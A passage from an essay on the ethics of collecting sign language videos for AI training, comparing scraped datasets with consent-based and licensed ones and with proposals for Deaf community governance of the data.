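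Keyes and Austin then obtained about 90 of the project's emails through a public records request, and found that much of this account was wrong. A folder of the complete videos was still online in April 2021, without a password. The records include 16 requests for the data. The team approved all of them, some after 2014, and at least one recipient later gave the data to his own students. In 2015 a colleague told Ricanek that 13 of the videos had gone offline and that the team couldn't share images from them without permission, but Ricanek approved sharing them anyway. The university had not considered the project subject to ethics review.

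The team's copies of those 13 videos still worked, although links to them would have stopped working. Keyes and Austin also found it easier than they expected to trace people from the old links. They reconstructed 29 videos and the profiles behind them, and 17 of the profiles included a name, an email address or another social media account. They wrote to seven people to tell them about the dataset, and none replied. The known complaints therefore come from a few people, and the views of most of the 38 are unknown.

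In Kayser-Bril's *Face recognition data set of trans people still available online*, an AlgorithmWatch article, Keyes says that many computer scientists still regard anything public as free to use. Researchers have published some of the faces from that dataset in papers, which are much harder to withdraw than a dataset.

The case also supports adding use as a sixth part of the description, a change Nissenbaum is considering. A university could collect the same transition videos under the same conditions to study how people talk about hormone therapy, or to build a system that recognises their faces. The original five parts might hardly differ between these projects, but the people in the videos would probably see them very differently. The same goes for a sign language dataset that one group uses for translation and another for face recognition.

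### Photos from Tinder

In a smaller case, according to The Verge, a researcher scraped 40,000 selfies from the dating app Tinder without permission and posted the dataset online, which drew some protest. The Verge's one-sentence account does not mention any safeguard. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (Chiodo, 2026), a set of course notes from Cambridge, includes an exercise on who might be accountable for the case.

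People put photos on Tinder so that possible partners can decide whether to meet them. The people who see the photos have normally joined the app and put up photos of their own. Anyone who downloads a dataset can look at the same faces without revealing anything in return. In Nissenbaum's terms, the scrape changed both the recipients and the transmission principle. It is a clearer breach than collecting a public YouTube video, because fewer people could see the photos before the scrape.

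### What users say about research on their posts

These cases suggest that some people object strongly, but they do not show how common the objection is. The most detailed figures come from a July 2016 survey of Twitter users, reported in *"Participant" Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics* (Fiesler and Proferes, 2018). Fiesler and Proferes recruited respondents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay, and analysed the answers of 268 people whose main account was public. Of these, 93% were in the United States.

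About 61% of respondents had not known that researchers sometimes use tweets. Some 43% thought researchers weren't allowed to use a tweet without the user's permission, and most of these believed that doing so would break researchers' ethical rules. When asked what the rule should be, 65% said researchers should not be able to use tweets without permission. But only 14% would refuse if a university researcher asked to use one of theirs, while 53% would agree and the rest said it would depend.

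Respondents also rated how they would feel if a study used one of their tweets in particular ways.

| How the study would use the tweet | Very or somewhat uncomfortable |
|---|---|
| Only a computer program analyses it | 17% |
| Human researchers read it | 37% |
| It is one of millions | 21% |
| It is one of a few dozen | 47% |
| Researchers have no other profile information | 20% |
| Researchers also analyse the public profile, such as username and location | 55% |
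| A paper quotes it anonymously | 26% |
| A paper quotes it with the username | 56% |
| The user had deleted it | 64% |
| Nobody tells the user | 67% |

These answers fit contextual integrity well, since discomfort ranges from 17% to 67% even though every tweet but the deleted one would still be public. Respondents were also less opposed to research than the demand for permission suggests. Half were comfortable with the general idea of using tweets in research, and only a fifth were uncomfortable. Telling respondents beforehand that researchers usually don't inform users may have pushed some answers towards discomfort. The sample was also small, mostly American and made up of people willing to answer surveys for money.

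Comparable figures for people who post video on TikTok, YouTube or Instagram are hard to find, and the Twitter results may not apply to them. Twitter users were most comfortable with studies that separated the tweet from its author. That separation is much harder with a video of someone signing, which suggests that people who post video would be less comfortable. But people who choose to appear on camera may also care less about privacy.

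The survey also described research as studying how people communicate or predicting the stock market and did not mention training AI systems. Better evidence would come from asking people who post signing videos what they think of specific uses of those videos, and reporting the results separately for learners, teachers and fluent signers.

### Whose expectations count

Without such evidence, someone has to decide what posters expect, and learners on TikTok have no written code to consult. Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), cites several critics who find the theory too ambiguous to give definite answers. One of them, James Rule, doubts that careful analysts would reach the same conclusion even from the same facts. Diamantis adds that in court this uncertainty would help whichever side has more money and experience, so even neutral judges would tend to favour companies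 that want data. Dataset builders have a similar advantage outside court because they usually decide for themselves what posters expected, and they have an obvious reason to interpret those expectations in their own favour.

Expectations can also change. If everyone learned that researchers scrape TikTok, people might come to expect it, and a rule based on their expectations would protect them less. A defender can answer that the theory concerns what people are entitled to expect, not what they predict. Patients who know that hospitals sometimes leak records are still entitled to confidentiality. Nissenbaum tests norms against interests and purposes for this reason, and she acknowledges that critics may call her trust in established norms naive because powerful people often shape them. The defender's answer seems right, but it complicates the theory, because the result then depends more on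 interests and purposes and less on what the person who posted the video had in mind.

A creator who seeks a large audience by adding popular hashtags and asking viewers to share a video has less reason to be surprised when it turns up elsewhere, but may still not want it in a training set. The woman in the gender-transition dataset was happy for strangers to watch her but objected to face-recognition research. Fiesler and Proferes found no relationship between how many followers people had and how comfortable they were with a study using one of their tweets. Their respondents had about 780 followers on average, so the result is weak evidence about professional creators, some of whom may welcome the attention or want payment.

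The same reasoning could also restrict journalism and criticism. A politician who posts a video for supporters doesn't want a reporter to check its claims, and few people expect a hostile review of their work. Even the audit of the gender-transition dataset went beyond what people had expected. Keyes and Austin read other researchers' emails, watched videos made for a different audience and traced the people in them, all without asking those people first. Without that work, the public would probably not have learned that the videos were still online.

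Contextual integrity can allow for this, because one of journalism's own purposes is to examine people who would rather be left alone. Defenders also distinguish between looking at one post and compiling thousands for a new purpose. Nissenbaum argues that ten people who each glance into someone's shopping cart on different days are not equivalent to one party that records and stores the contents every time. The builder of a large dataset may never have watched most of its videos, as a critic discussing a single video normally would have, and the makers can't reply as they could to a critic because they don't know their videos were used.

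Fiesler and Proferes' Twitter survey complicates this distinction. Respondents minded less about being one of millions of people in a study than one of a few dozen, but they were more troubled by researchers gathering a lot about one person. While 27% were uncomfortable with a study using one of their tweets, 49% were uncomfortable with a study using their entire Twitter history. Video datasets can include many people and also gather a lot about each of them. YouTube-ASL, for example, covers thousands of channels and has more than four videos from each on average.

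Scale can't be the only test. A newspaper investigating whether TikTok hides deaf creators' videos from other users might need to collect thousands of them without asking the creators. That would also be a new purpose, but many of the creators would probably support it, and the newspaper could publish its findings without sharing the videos.

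## The view that signers must be asked first

Under contextual integrity, dataset builders judge what a signer would have expected. Some researchers think the builders should ask her instead. Microsoft's ASL Citizen team calls contributors' consent "paramount" and warns that scraping without it erodes the community's trust. In *3D-LEX v1.0*, Ranum, Otterspeer and colleagues (2024) criticise public sign language datasets built without the informed consent of the people in them, particularly those taken from YouTube. They add that a person's deafness is sensitive information.

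For 3D-LEX, five native signers recorded 1,000 signs in American Sign Language and 1,000 in Sign Language of the Netherlands. They gave informed consent and were paid, and the motion-capture equipment stored their movements but not their images. But even critics of scraped data seem to find it difficult to avoid altogether. To test the recordings, the team trained a recognition system on WLASL, a collection of single signs that Microsoft lists as scraped and lacking consent.

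### What valid consent requires

On this view, a signed form counts as consent only if the signer understands what she is agreeing to, knows who will use her video and for what, is free to refuse, and has some way to withdraw if she changes her mind.

Written English is a second language for many deaf Americans, which can make consent materials hard to understand. Microsoft's team presented its recruitment and consent materials first in American Sign Language, using short videos, and Deaf researchers dealt with participants directly. In *Exploring Collection of Sign Language Videos through Crowdsourcing*, Bragg, Glasser and colleagues (2022) also found it hard to explain the goals of machine learning to people without technical training. Some contributors recorded a different sign with the same meaning as the one requested, probably without realising that this would put a wrong label in the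 training data. People who don't understand how a synonym affects a model may also struggle to foresee what a model could do with their faces.

The uses named in a consent form need to be fairly specific. *How2Sign* (Duarte, Palaskar and colleagues, 2020) reports that its signers agreed to let the team record them and publish the data for research. The team then used 28 hours of video of two signers to train a model that copies one person's movements onto a realistic video of the other. A general research consent form would cover this, but a signer who expected a translation project might be surprised to see herself signing sentences she never signed. A better form would ask about synthetic video separately.

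A free choice can also include options between yes and no. Ranum, Wessels and colleagues (2024), in *The NGT200 Dataset Geometric Multi-View Isolated Sign Recognition*, recorded three native signers of Sign Language of the Netherlands. Two let the team release both their videos and their pose landmarks, and the third allowed only the landmarks. If the only choice had been to release everything or nothing, the third signer might have declined or felt pressured to show their face. Recruitment can add pressure too. Microsoft's team found people partly through Deaf researchers' social networks, which helps with trust but may make refusing awkward.

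Contributors to ASL Citizen who changed their minds could search through everything they had submitted and delete or re-record their videos. This works well until the dataset is public, because other people then have copies.

Accepting a platform's terms meets none of these conditions. The terms are a long legal text in a written language, and they name no particular research project. A deaf creator can't accept the hosting but decline the research, and deleting a video doesn't remove existing copies. Microsoft's team also notes that hosting platforms and creators typically don't allow scraping, so it would be odd to treat the terms as consent to it.

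### Recording people who have agreed

FSboard, funded by Google, is a good example of a fairly large dataset collected with signers' consent. It contains fingerspelling, in which signers spell out words letter by letter, and is meant to let deaf people enter text on a phone without typing. Two of the three researchers behind YouTube-ASL, a scraped dataset, also worked on FSboard.

*FSboard* (Georg, Tanzer and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Deaf Professional Arts Network, a non-profit media company whose employees mainly use American Sign Language, recruited the signers and obtained their consent. The company posted phones to them, and 147 people completed the task. They received about $300 for 1,000 phrases, which usually took 8 to 12 hours. The consent process made clear that the dataset would be public and that viewers could identify the signers' faces. The names, addresses and phone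 numbers they spelled were randomly generated, so nobody had to reveal their own. Scraped video can't offer that protection, because it was recorded before the researchers collected it.

The release terms protect signers less than the recruitment process did. Georg and colleagues ask users to blur faces in publications and not to identify the signers or make deepfakes of them. But they released the videos under a Creative Commons licence (CC BY 4.0) that lets anyone reuse and adapt them, even commercially, in return for credit, so the requests depend largely on goodwill. FSboard also used public video indirectly. Faults in the recording app left many phrases with the wrong start and end times, and the team corrected them using a model first trained on captioned YouTube videos.

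For ASL Citizen, 52 deaf and hard-of-hearing people from 16 US states recorded themselves on webcams, mostly in everyday surroundings. Ethics boards at Microsoft and Boston University reviewed the project. Contributors received a $30 gift card for every 300 videos, or only about $8,300 in total for the dataset's 83,399 videos. Staff watched every video and blurred the background in nearly 600 of them because it showed another person, a certificate or a religious symbol. Blurring is a practical way to protect bystanders, and a scraper could do the same, but would have to watch the footage.

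Microsoft's team also compared its data with WLASL. On the same test videos, covering 1,075 signs, a system trained on ASL Citizen chose the right sign 74% of the time, while one trained on WLASL did so 8% of the time. ASL Citizen is about four times larger, but size explains only part of the gap. A system trained on half of ASL Citizen's training videos, roughly as many as WLASL has in total, still scored 48% on a harder test with the full vocabulary of 2,731 signs. The test videos also came from the same collection as ASL Citizen's training videos, which gave the system trained on ASL Citizen a considerable advantage. The comparison is good evidence for collecting data with a particular use in mind, but it doesn't show that consent itself makes a model more accurate.

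How2Sign is the closest of these datasets to what a translation system needs, because it has whole sentences. Its 11 signers translated English instructional videos, and Carnegie Mellon University's ethics board approved the procedures. The dataset also includes the original speech from those videos, but the signers' consent does not cover the speakers, who did not take part in the signing recordings.

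### Permission from a broadcaster or channel

Researchers can also get permission from whoever holds the rights to existing footage. This is much faster than filming, but the rights holder may not be the signer.

Albanie, Varol and colleagues (2021) present BOBSL in *BBC-Oxford British Sign Language Dataset*. The dataset contains about 1,467 hours of BBC programmes broadcast between 2007 and 2020, with 39 sign language interpreters. The BBC provided the footage under a data-sharing agreement that allows non-commercial research. A supplier, Red Bee Media, provides the interpreting. Albanie and colleagues write that the company has indicated that it and its staff "are happy for their footage to be used for research purposes".

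That sentence is better evidence of consent than most scraped datasets have, but it is a company's statement about its staff and does not establish that each of the 39 interpreters agreed. Some of them may have left during the 13 years of broadcasts, and those who still depended on the company for work may have been reluctant to object. It is also unclear whether "research purposes" meant anything as specific as training a translation system. The BBC clearly gave permission and the interpreters knew they were appearing on national television, but under this view their own consent to the research is still uncertain.

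BOBSL has an unusually strong provision for removing data. Every research group must sign a form that obliges it to delete part or all of the dataset if told to. FSboard's signers gave much clearer consent, but its public licence contains no such obligation. The number of interpreters in BOBSL may have fallen since its release, as *Recognising BSL Fingerspelling in Continuous Signing Sequences* (2026) reports 37 signers. This could equally be a corrected count, because the original team relied partly on face-recognition software to tell the interpreters apart.

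DailyMoth-70h is a simpler case. Rust and colleagues licensed 496 videos from the host of The Daily Moth, a news channel in American Sign Language. The recordings total 76.9 hours and show one signer. If that signer is the host, as seems likely, the person on screen granted the rights, and the agreement comes close to individual consent. The team published the dataset for non-commercial use but not the price or terms of the agreement, so outsiders can't tell how specific it was.

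The same channel, The Daily Moth, was probably already in scraped datasets. Rust and colleagues chose test videos posted after January 2022 to avoid overlap with YouTube-ASL and OpenASL, a precaution that makes sense only if those datasets might contain the channel's earlier videos. Meta's researchers then asked for and received the kind of footage that other teams had taken without asking.

### What 984 hours would cost

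Paying signers for 984 hours, the length of YouTube-ASL, would cost $24,600 to $36,900 at the rate FSboard paid. Its signers received $300 for 8 to 12 hours, or $25 to $37.50 an hour. This estimate can be used to test a possible defense of scraping, that nobody could afford to collect a dataset of that size from paid volunteers.

This is far too low, because an hour of work does not produce an hour of footage. In How2Sign, each recorded hour took about three hours of preparation, recording and review. FSboard's yield was lower still. Its signers spent time reading prompts and pressing buttons, and the team had to discard some phrases. The 147 signers produced 266 hours of footage, and each received the $300 once or twice. The total was therefore between $44,100 and $88,200, or $166 to $332 per hour of footage.

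Captioning could cost much more than the signing. FSboard and How2Sign avoided most of this cost because their signers started from English text. If people signed whatever they liked, someone would have to translate it afterwards. How2Sign doesn't report a price for translation, but its linguists needed an hour to transcribe 90 seconds of video sign by sign into English words, which is called glossing. Translation should be quicker, so the glossing rate is a generous upper limit.

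| Assumption | Cost of 984 hours |
|---|---|
| One hour of footage per paid hour | $24,600 to $36,900 |
| Three hours of work per recorded hour, as in How2Sign | $73,800 to $110,700 |
| FSboard's payments per hour of footage | $163,000 to $326,000 |
| How2Sign's three hours, plus captioning as slow as glossing | $1.06 million to $1.59 million |

These figures leave out recruitment, equipment and most staff time. Recruitment costs depend more on the number of signers than on the number of hours. If finding and briefing each signer cost an illustrative $100, 147 signers would add about $15,000. Recruiting one signer for each of YouTube-ASL's 2,519 channels would add about $250,000. It is therefore expensive to recruit a wide variety of signers, which is the main thing public video provides.

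Scripted signing would plausibly cost a few hundred thousand dollars in total. The longest training run by Rust and colleagues used 64 high-end processors for about two weeks, which would cost around $43,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per processor per hour. A large technology company that runs many such experiments could afford to pay signers, so the cost argument is weakest for the companies that have done the most scraping. A university group working on a sign language with a few thousand users often could not afford to, although it would also need fewer hours of signing to improve on what exists.

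### Fewer signers and more careful signing

Even well-funded projects have recruited far fewer people than a YouTube search finds, and the people available may not be the ones a project needs. In 3D-LEX, for example, only one of the five signers had American Sign Language as a primary language. The other four, whose primary language was Sign Language of the Netherlands, recorded 811 of the 1,000 American signs.

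People may also sign differently when they know that researchers are recording them. Duarte and colleagues warn that signers who have given consent "may monitor their production more carefully than usual". How2Sign's method probably made this worse. The signers translated while watching a subtitled English video at three-quarters of normal speed. Five of the eleven signers were hearing, and they tended to describe their signing as a mixture of American Sign Language and contact signing, which borrows from English. A system trained on such material may do poorly on fast conversation between deaf friends.

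But scraped video has this problem too. People who post on YouTube also know they are on camera, can record a second take and may sign slowly for learners. BOBSL's interpreters were translating English under time pressure, so their signing isn't conversational either. And people who consent to being recorded don't always slow down. FSboard's signers fingerspelled common phrases at about 65 words a minute on average, in line with published rates for conversation, though fingerspelling can vary much less than full signing.

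Remote crowdsourcing, in which people record themselves at home through a website, addresses some of these objections. In the crowdsourcing study by Bragg and colleagues, 29 people from 11 US states and Canada recorded 1,906 videos of single signs. Two linguists checked a sample of 180, and at least one of them judged 97% suitable for training a model. Seven participants recorded 180 videos beyond those requested. ASL Citizen then used an improved version of the website and collected more than 40 times as many videos.

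The 29 participants were not a cross-section of signers, since 19 were hearing, 23 were women, and most were white. About three quarters of those who answered the questions reported at least one concern, even though they had agreed to take part. Deaf and hard-of-hearing participants most often mentioned who would own the videos, while hearing participants most often mentioned privacy. Individual consent forms don't settle ownership, which is one reason some people want Deaf communities to control such data collectively.

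The larger limitation is that this method has worked for single signs, but translation needs sentences. Contributors can copy one sign from a short video, but Bragg and colleagues expect that they would find it difficult to remember and repeat a long sentence. Asking people to tell a story in their own words would avoid this problem and should produce more natural signing, but it would bring back the cost of translating what they signed. For now, crowdsourcing is a convincing alternative to scraping for sign dictionaries and a promising but unproven one for translation.

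### Writing to channel owners

Dataset builders could ask first and still keep the variety of public video by writing to the people who posted it. If a message and a reminder took 15 minutes per channel, contacting the owners of all 2,519 YouTube-ASL channels would take about 630 hours. That is a lot of work, but Google had already paid three native signers to spend months choosing the videos.

Even a low response rate could yield a large dataset. If 10% of the owners agreed, and their channels were of average size, the dataset would have about 98 hours of video from 252 channels. That is more footage than How2Sign has, from over 20 times as many sources, and the signing would be what people chose to post rather than translations made in a studio. The total could be considerably higher or lower depending on whether the owners of a few large channels agreed.

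It is hard to judge whether 10% is realistic. The Daily Moth's host agreed to a licence, but JWSign's publisher had not answered when the dataset came out, and Karl Ricanek gave no response rate for the gender-transition videos. The seven people who did not reply to Keyes and Austin had been sent unwelcome news about old videos rather than offered a choice or payment. A team planning a new dataset could learn more by writing to 100 randomly chosen channels, offering half of them payment, and publishing how many replied, refused and agreed.

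The people who reply would differ from those who don't, since professional teachers and news presenters probably check their messages more often than someone who posted three videos in 2014. The message would also have to ask who appears in each video and request that person's agreement, preferably with a short explanation in sign language. This would take a single exchange for a channel where one adult talks to the camera, but it could mean tracing dozens of people for a school or an interview programme.

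On this view, silence counts as refusal, which would exclude videos from abandoned accounts and videos of people who have died. Some of these may be valuable records of older signing. A dataset builder could make an exception for historical material, as archives sometimes do, but would have to justify it on grounds other than consent.

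## The view that Deaf communities should govern sign language data

Some people would object to a sign language dataset even if everyone in it had agreed to take part. They hold that a signer can give permission for her own face and her own stories, but not for a project that will affect everyone who uses her language. In their view, Deaf communities should have a say in who collects the data, how others use it and who profits. (Many writers capitalise *Deaf* when they mean a cultural and linguistic community rather than hearing loss.)

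### Effects on people outside the dataset

A hospital that bought an automatic translator would use it with deaf patients who had never contributed a video. Bragg and colleagues point out that the people who choose and pay for interpreting are often hearing, don't depend on the result and can't judge its quality. They therefore have a reason to pick the cheapest service that satisfies the law. Many hospitals already use remote interpreters on a screen because this is quick and cheap. A faulty or badly placed screen can leave a patient unable to follow the doctor or give informed consent. A poor translator could cause the same harm more widely, and the signers who supplied its training data could not have accepted that risk on the patients' behalf.

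The technology may also change the language. Software can probably recognise simple signs accompanied by mouthed words more easily than signs that depict a scene, so people who rely on it may start to avoid depiction. The British Deaf Association (2025) has a similar worry about British Sign Language, which English speakers have repeatedly tried to remodel on English grammar. It also asks where the profits will go and suggests, among other things, that companies pay a percentage of their turnover towards documenting the language, teaching hearing families to sign or training deaf teachers.

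English speech recognition also affects people who never supplied a recording, but hardly anyone thinks English speakers should vote on it. Defenders of community governance answer that signing communities are small and that hearing people run most of the institutions they depend on. Deaf people also have reason to distrust decisions that others make for them, because schools have routinely failed to give deaf children a language they can use and some governments forcibly sterilised deaf people.

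### Five kinds of ownership

People arguing over who owns sign language data often mean different things by "ownership." Bragg and colleagues distinguish five kinds of ownership, most of which bring burdens as well as powers.

| Kind of ownership | What the owner gains | What comes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Control of the stored files and of access to them | Paying for servers and guarding against breaches |
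| Legal | The right to act against anyone who breaks the terms of use | Legal responsibility for managing the data |
| Monetary | The right to sell access | Any financial losses |
| Cultural and linguistic | A claim to a say in collection, use, sharing or profit | No agreement on what rights the claim includes |
| Perceived | Public recognition as the rightful owner | Blame if someone misuses the data |

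Some apparent conflicts disappear once people say which kind of governance they want. A university could store the files and carry the legal risk while a Deaf organisation decided which projects may use them. Full ownership by all deaf people, or even by all contributors, would be much harder to manage, because someone still has to answer deletion requests and protect the server from attacks.

Bragg and colleagues describe these claims without endorsing them. They suggest that a project may cause less concern about cultural appropriation if deaf people lead it or take a significant part, if a Deaf organisation owns the data, or if the project pays or donates to Deaf organisations. These remedies differ greatly, because a company that makes a donation keeps the control over the data that it would give up by transferring ownership.

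They write that compiling scraped videos without the signers' awareness "may feel exploitative", but they do not report how many signers feel that way. They also suggest that deaf signers may be a minority of those who post signing videos, even though a good dataset needs them. Dataset builders therefore most need videos from the people with the strongest cultural claim.

Bragg and colleagues acknowledge that releasing all the data publicly could let deaf developers with little money use it, but they note that this would also make harmful uses hard to prevent. They add that far more hearing people than deaf people would be able to exploit the data. Deaf researchers would need training and funding as well as access.

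### Who sets the research agenda

*Systemic Biases in Sign Language AI Research* (Desai, De Meulder and colleagues, 2024) reviews 101 papers from 2021 to 2023 on software that takes signing as its input. All five reviewers are deaf or hard of hearing. They formed the team that way partly so they could discuss bias without worrying about how hearing collaborators would react.

They found that 64 of the papers mainly presented their work as a way to overcome communication barriers between deaf people and hearing society. Few studied a sign language for its own sake. Of the 43 public datasets that the papers used, 12 had no information on what kind of signers they contained. Three contained only interpreters, and 41 of the 60 papers on continuous signing used these datasets. Most interpreters are hearing, and deaf viewers have had trouble understanding some of the broadcasts that researchers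 use as training data.

Desai and colleagues think these choices reflect what is convenient for hearing researchers who don't sign. In their experience, deaf researchers are often invited onto projects only after others have chosen the question and the team, and sometimes when the paper is nearly finished. They mention scraping as one of several cheap ways to get more data, and ask who gets to decide whether the extra data is worth the bias it may bring.

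The review is good evidence about the field's research topics and data, but weaker evidence about the cause, because it did not compare papers led by deaf researchers with papers led by hearing ones. Deaf involvement also does not prevent every problem. Two of the reviewers had worked on ASL Citizen, and they criticise it for asking contributors to copy another person's version of each sign instead of giving their own.

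### What 42 people told a survey

There is little direct evidence of what deaf people want. For *Nothing about us without us* (2025), Atwell, Bragg and colleagues ran an international survey about sign language technology from June 2024 to May 2025. They contacted more than 120 people and organisations in 35 countries and posted in 39 Facebook groups, but only 42 people completed the survey. Of these, 21 were deaf, 12 hard of hearing and nine hearing.

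The most common concerns were that hearing people would make money from the technology (chosen by 81% of deaf respondents) and that few deaf people were leading or contributing to it (71%). Only a third of hearing respondents shared the concern about money. One deaf researcher described feeling "slowly" pushed out of the field.

Asked whether anyone should develop sign language technology, 13 of the 21 deaf respondents said yes, one said no and seven gave another answer. Some of those who wrote explanations said their support depended on deaf people's involvement.

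The sample was so small that a single deaf person's answer changes a percentage by almost five points. It leaned towards North America and social media users, and the questions were in written rather than signed languages. All four researchers are hearing, which they acknowledge may have shaped their analysis. Respondents chose their concerns from a list based on earlier US research, although they could add their own.

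The survey had no questions about scraping videos from YouTube or TikTok, and its list of concerns did not include consent or data ownership. Someone who dislikes hearing-owned companies profiting from sign language may well dislike scraping too, but might accept it from a deaf-led project. The survey is evidence that leadership and profit matter to many deaf people, but not that they want a community body to control the data.

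### Proposed rules

The European Union of the Deaf, a federation of national associations, has published some of the most detailed proposals. *Ethical Framework on AI and Sign Language* (Venade, 2025) would require signers' informed consent before collection and renewed consent for any use beyond the original purpose. Signers would be paid in proportion to the scale and duration of the use. Developers could not train on sign language data without "robust safeguards" for its cultural and linguistic integrity, though the framework does not define these safeguards or specify who would check them.

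A declaration in Venade's *Sign Language in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further. It would require Deaf professionals to directly lead the development of sign language systems, and training data to come from recordings of deaf native signers, never interpreters. It would also let contributors revoke their consent and prohibit sharing the data with third parties without additional written permission.

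Scraping clearly fails these tests, but BOBSL also fails them because it uses interpreters, How2Sign because it includes hearing signers, and FSboard because it has an open licence. A developer who followed the declaration strictly would have almost no existing data to use.

The restriction to native signers is the hardest part to defend. Desai and colleagues report that 95% of deaf children are born to hearing families, and many of these children learn to sign late or not at all. A system trained only on native signers could work badly for deaf people who learned as teenagers. The declaration itself says that AI systems should represent all life experiences and varieties of signing, which is difficult if the data excludes so many deaf signers.

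The review by Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues, a team of deaf and hearing researchers, draws four more flexible conditions from earlier work:

- Signers receive accessible information and give consent in a native sign language, not only on a written form.
- The project sets clear limits on reuse, especially if it releases the data openly.
- An explicit policy covers each signer's name, image and likeness, including whether anyone may build a realistic avatar from their face, body or signing style.
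- Contributors receive fair pay and a share of the benefits when their data supports commercial products or major grants.

A well-funded project could meet all four, and existing datasets already meet some. But the four mostly protect individual contributors. The community's role comes from a separate recommendation that deaf people lead projects, sit on advisory boards or work as paid consultants from the start.

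International bodies have been slower to set rules for training data. The World Federation of the Deaf issued a joint statement on signing avatars in 2018, and one of its more recent workshops gave participants a checklist for judging sign language AI projects, starting with their data. Its president, Joseph Murray, said in April 2026 that the priority was still "developing formal positions", according to Gallaudet University's *Where Gallaudet stands at the intersection of sign language and artificial intelligence*. Murray was drawing on a consultation in Nairobi, where deaf decision-makers from 50 countries had clear expectations about consent and decision-making power.

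The Coalition for Sign Language Equity in Technology (CoSET) has focused on finished products. According to MultiLingual's *CoSET SAFE AI Task Force Proposes a Risk Framework for Automated Interpreting*, the coalition's toolkit helps organisations judge the quality, safety and ethics of automated interpreting. This is useful to a hospital choosing a service, but deciding which videos a developer may train on is a different task.

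Murray and CoSET took part in a summit on sign language and AI at Boston University in April 2026. It brought together 220 people, most of them Deaf, with staff from companies including Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The programme covered data ownership, consent, pay and "cultural sovereignty". The organisers' account, Boston University's *The First SLxAI Summit on Sign Language Technology*, describes discussions about handling data and building datasets responsibly but mentions no agreed rule on scraped video.

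### Likeness rights and synthetic signers

Community and individual claims overlap most when software generates a signing person. Venade's framework treats a signer's face, expressions and signing style as part of their professional and cultural identity, and would require separate written permission to copy them in an avatar. The British Deaf Association also wants protection for people whose likeness appears in AI output, such as deaf translators.

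Separate permission for avatars makes sense because an avatar, unlike a written translation, can make a recognisable person appear to sign a political message or bad medical advice. A signer could reasonably agree to translation research but refuse the use of their videos for avatars.

Signing style is harder to regulate than faces, because a developer can put one person's movements on an invented body, and a model trained on thousands of people may produce a style that belongs to none of them. A teacher would have a plausible complaint if her students recognised her signing on an avatar with a different face. But if the avatar signed in a style common among Black signers in the United States, perhaps no individual signer would have such a complaint.

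Community governance could fill that gap. A group of Black deaf signers could judge whether the avatar represented their signing accurately and respectfully, even though no individual's likeness was at stake. But giving them a legal right over a style would be difficult, since people learn styles from one another and many signers who use this one might welcome the avatar.

### Who speaks for a community

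If Deaf communities are to govern sign language data, someone must be able to give or refuse permission for them. National associations are the obvious candidates. The British Deaf Association, for example, describes itself as the country's recognised representative body for signers. But many deaf people belong to no association, and Bragg and colleagues emphasise that there is no single deaf community even among people who share a sign language. A dataset such as YouTube-SL-25, with more than 25 sign languages, would need permission from dozens of bodies, some of which might lack the staff to answer.

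Organisations also have their own interests. Gallaudet, a university for deaf and hard-of-hearing students in Washington, has a large collection of American Sign Language material, which its provost has said is very valuable to AI companies. A fellowship from the company Signly supported Venade's book for the European Union of the Deaf. A body that might sell data or accept industry funding should disclose this when it decides what others may collect, though neither fact discredits their proposals.

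Defenders of the view have anticipated much of this. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues want governance to include deafblind signers, Black signers and people from different regions, not only prominent individuals and representatives of organisations. Desai and colleagues warn that calls for Deaf leadership can become tokenism or give more power to those who already have the most. They don't claim to know how to settle disagreements, but they argue that people with a larger stake should make the decisions even if they don't have all the answers.

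Even an imperfect board, if it had deaf members from varied backgrounds, would probably notice problems missed by the few researchers at a company or university who currently decide for everyone. That is a weaker reason to treat the board's approval as the community's consent, particularly if most signers have never heard of the board. It could earn more trust by publishing its members' names, its funding and the reasons for its decisions, and by explaining those decisions in sign language.

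### A signer who wants to contribute

Suppose a deaf creator wants to sell her videos to a company to train translation software, and her national association opposes the deal. If the association could forbid it, it would be overriding a deaf adult's decision about her own work in the name of a movement that objects to other people deciding for deaf people. Some of the deaf respondents who told Atwell and colleagues that the technology should go ahead might be in her position.

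One reply is that the community needs to govern only the combined collection. YouTube-ASL's channels supplied about 23 minutes of video each on average, so one creator's decision would make little difference to a translation model. Creators could license their own videos to anyone, while a community board decided who could use a large shared archive. This fits the British Deaf Association's position that communities do not fully own their languages in law but that deaf people have "a moral authority" over British Sign Language. An association with moral authority can criticise a creator's licensing contract and ask others not to take part, but it can't cancel the contract.

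The reply is weaker for a creator with a large archive. The Daily Moth's host licensed enough video for a whole dataset in a single agreement, without needing other deaf people's approval.

Even then, a veto seems hard to justify. Most of the harm to other deaf people would come later, if a hospital replaced interpreters with a bad translation system. An association could campaign against that purchase or help set the standards for it. The case for community control is stronger for shared archives, public funding and the use of finished systems than for one adult's decision to license her own videos.

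### Hearing learners

These proposals would affect hearing learners mainly by keeping their videos out of training data. None would require learners to get permission to sign or to post a video. Linguists at Gallaudet University advise developers not to train models on new signers or hearing interpreters, because the best examples come from people who depend on the language and use it every day. Following that advice would have excluded many of the videos that the TikTok-SL-8 team found under hashtags for learners.

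This would give the learner some privacy, although the linguists' purpose is to protect the language. It would be a problem for anyone building a tool to correct learners' mistakes, since the tool would need examples of those mistakes. The learner could consent to the use of her own video, and deaf teachers could decide whether the tool taught the language properly. Bragg and colleagues count students, teachers and relatives as part of signing communities, so learners would also have some claim to join the discussion.

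Hearing people who grew up signing with deaf parents may have sign language as their first language, but the declaration in Venade's book would exclude them because it accepts only deaf native signers. The Gallaudet linguists' emphasis on daily use seems a better guide because it could admit some of these people, as well as deaf people who learned to sign late, while still excluding a beginner's homework.

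### Where the four views part

The four views disagree about whether posting a video publicly is enough to permit its use in a dataset, whether that use must fit the setting in which the video was shared, and whether the signer or her community must also agree. They also differ on what could make up for not asking permission. Disguising the signer might satisfy someone who mainly worries that she could be recognized, but not someone who objects to outsiders profiting from the language. A chance to refuse or withdraw later might satisfy some defenders of public posting, but those who insist on prior consent would say it comes too late. Privacy law, platform terms and copyright law limit what dataset builders may do whichever view they hold, and each gives rights to different people.

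## Can a signer be made unrecognisable?

How well a disguise works depends on who is looking. A stranger with a web browser needs a name or a link to identify a signer, but a friend may recognise her from only a few seconds of familiar movement, so measures that stop strangers often don't stop friends. Someone with identification software needs other footage of her, which is easy to get if she has a public channel.

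### Usernames and hashed IDs

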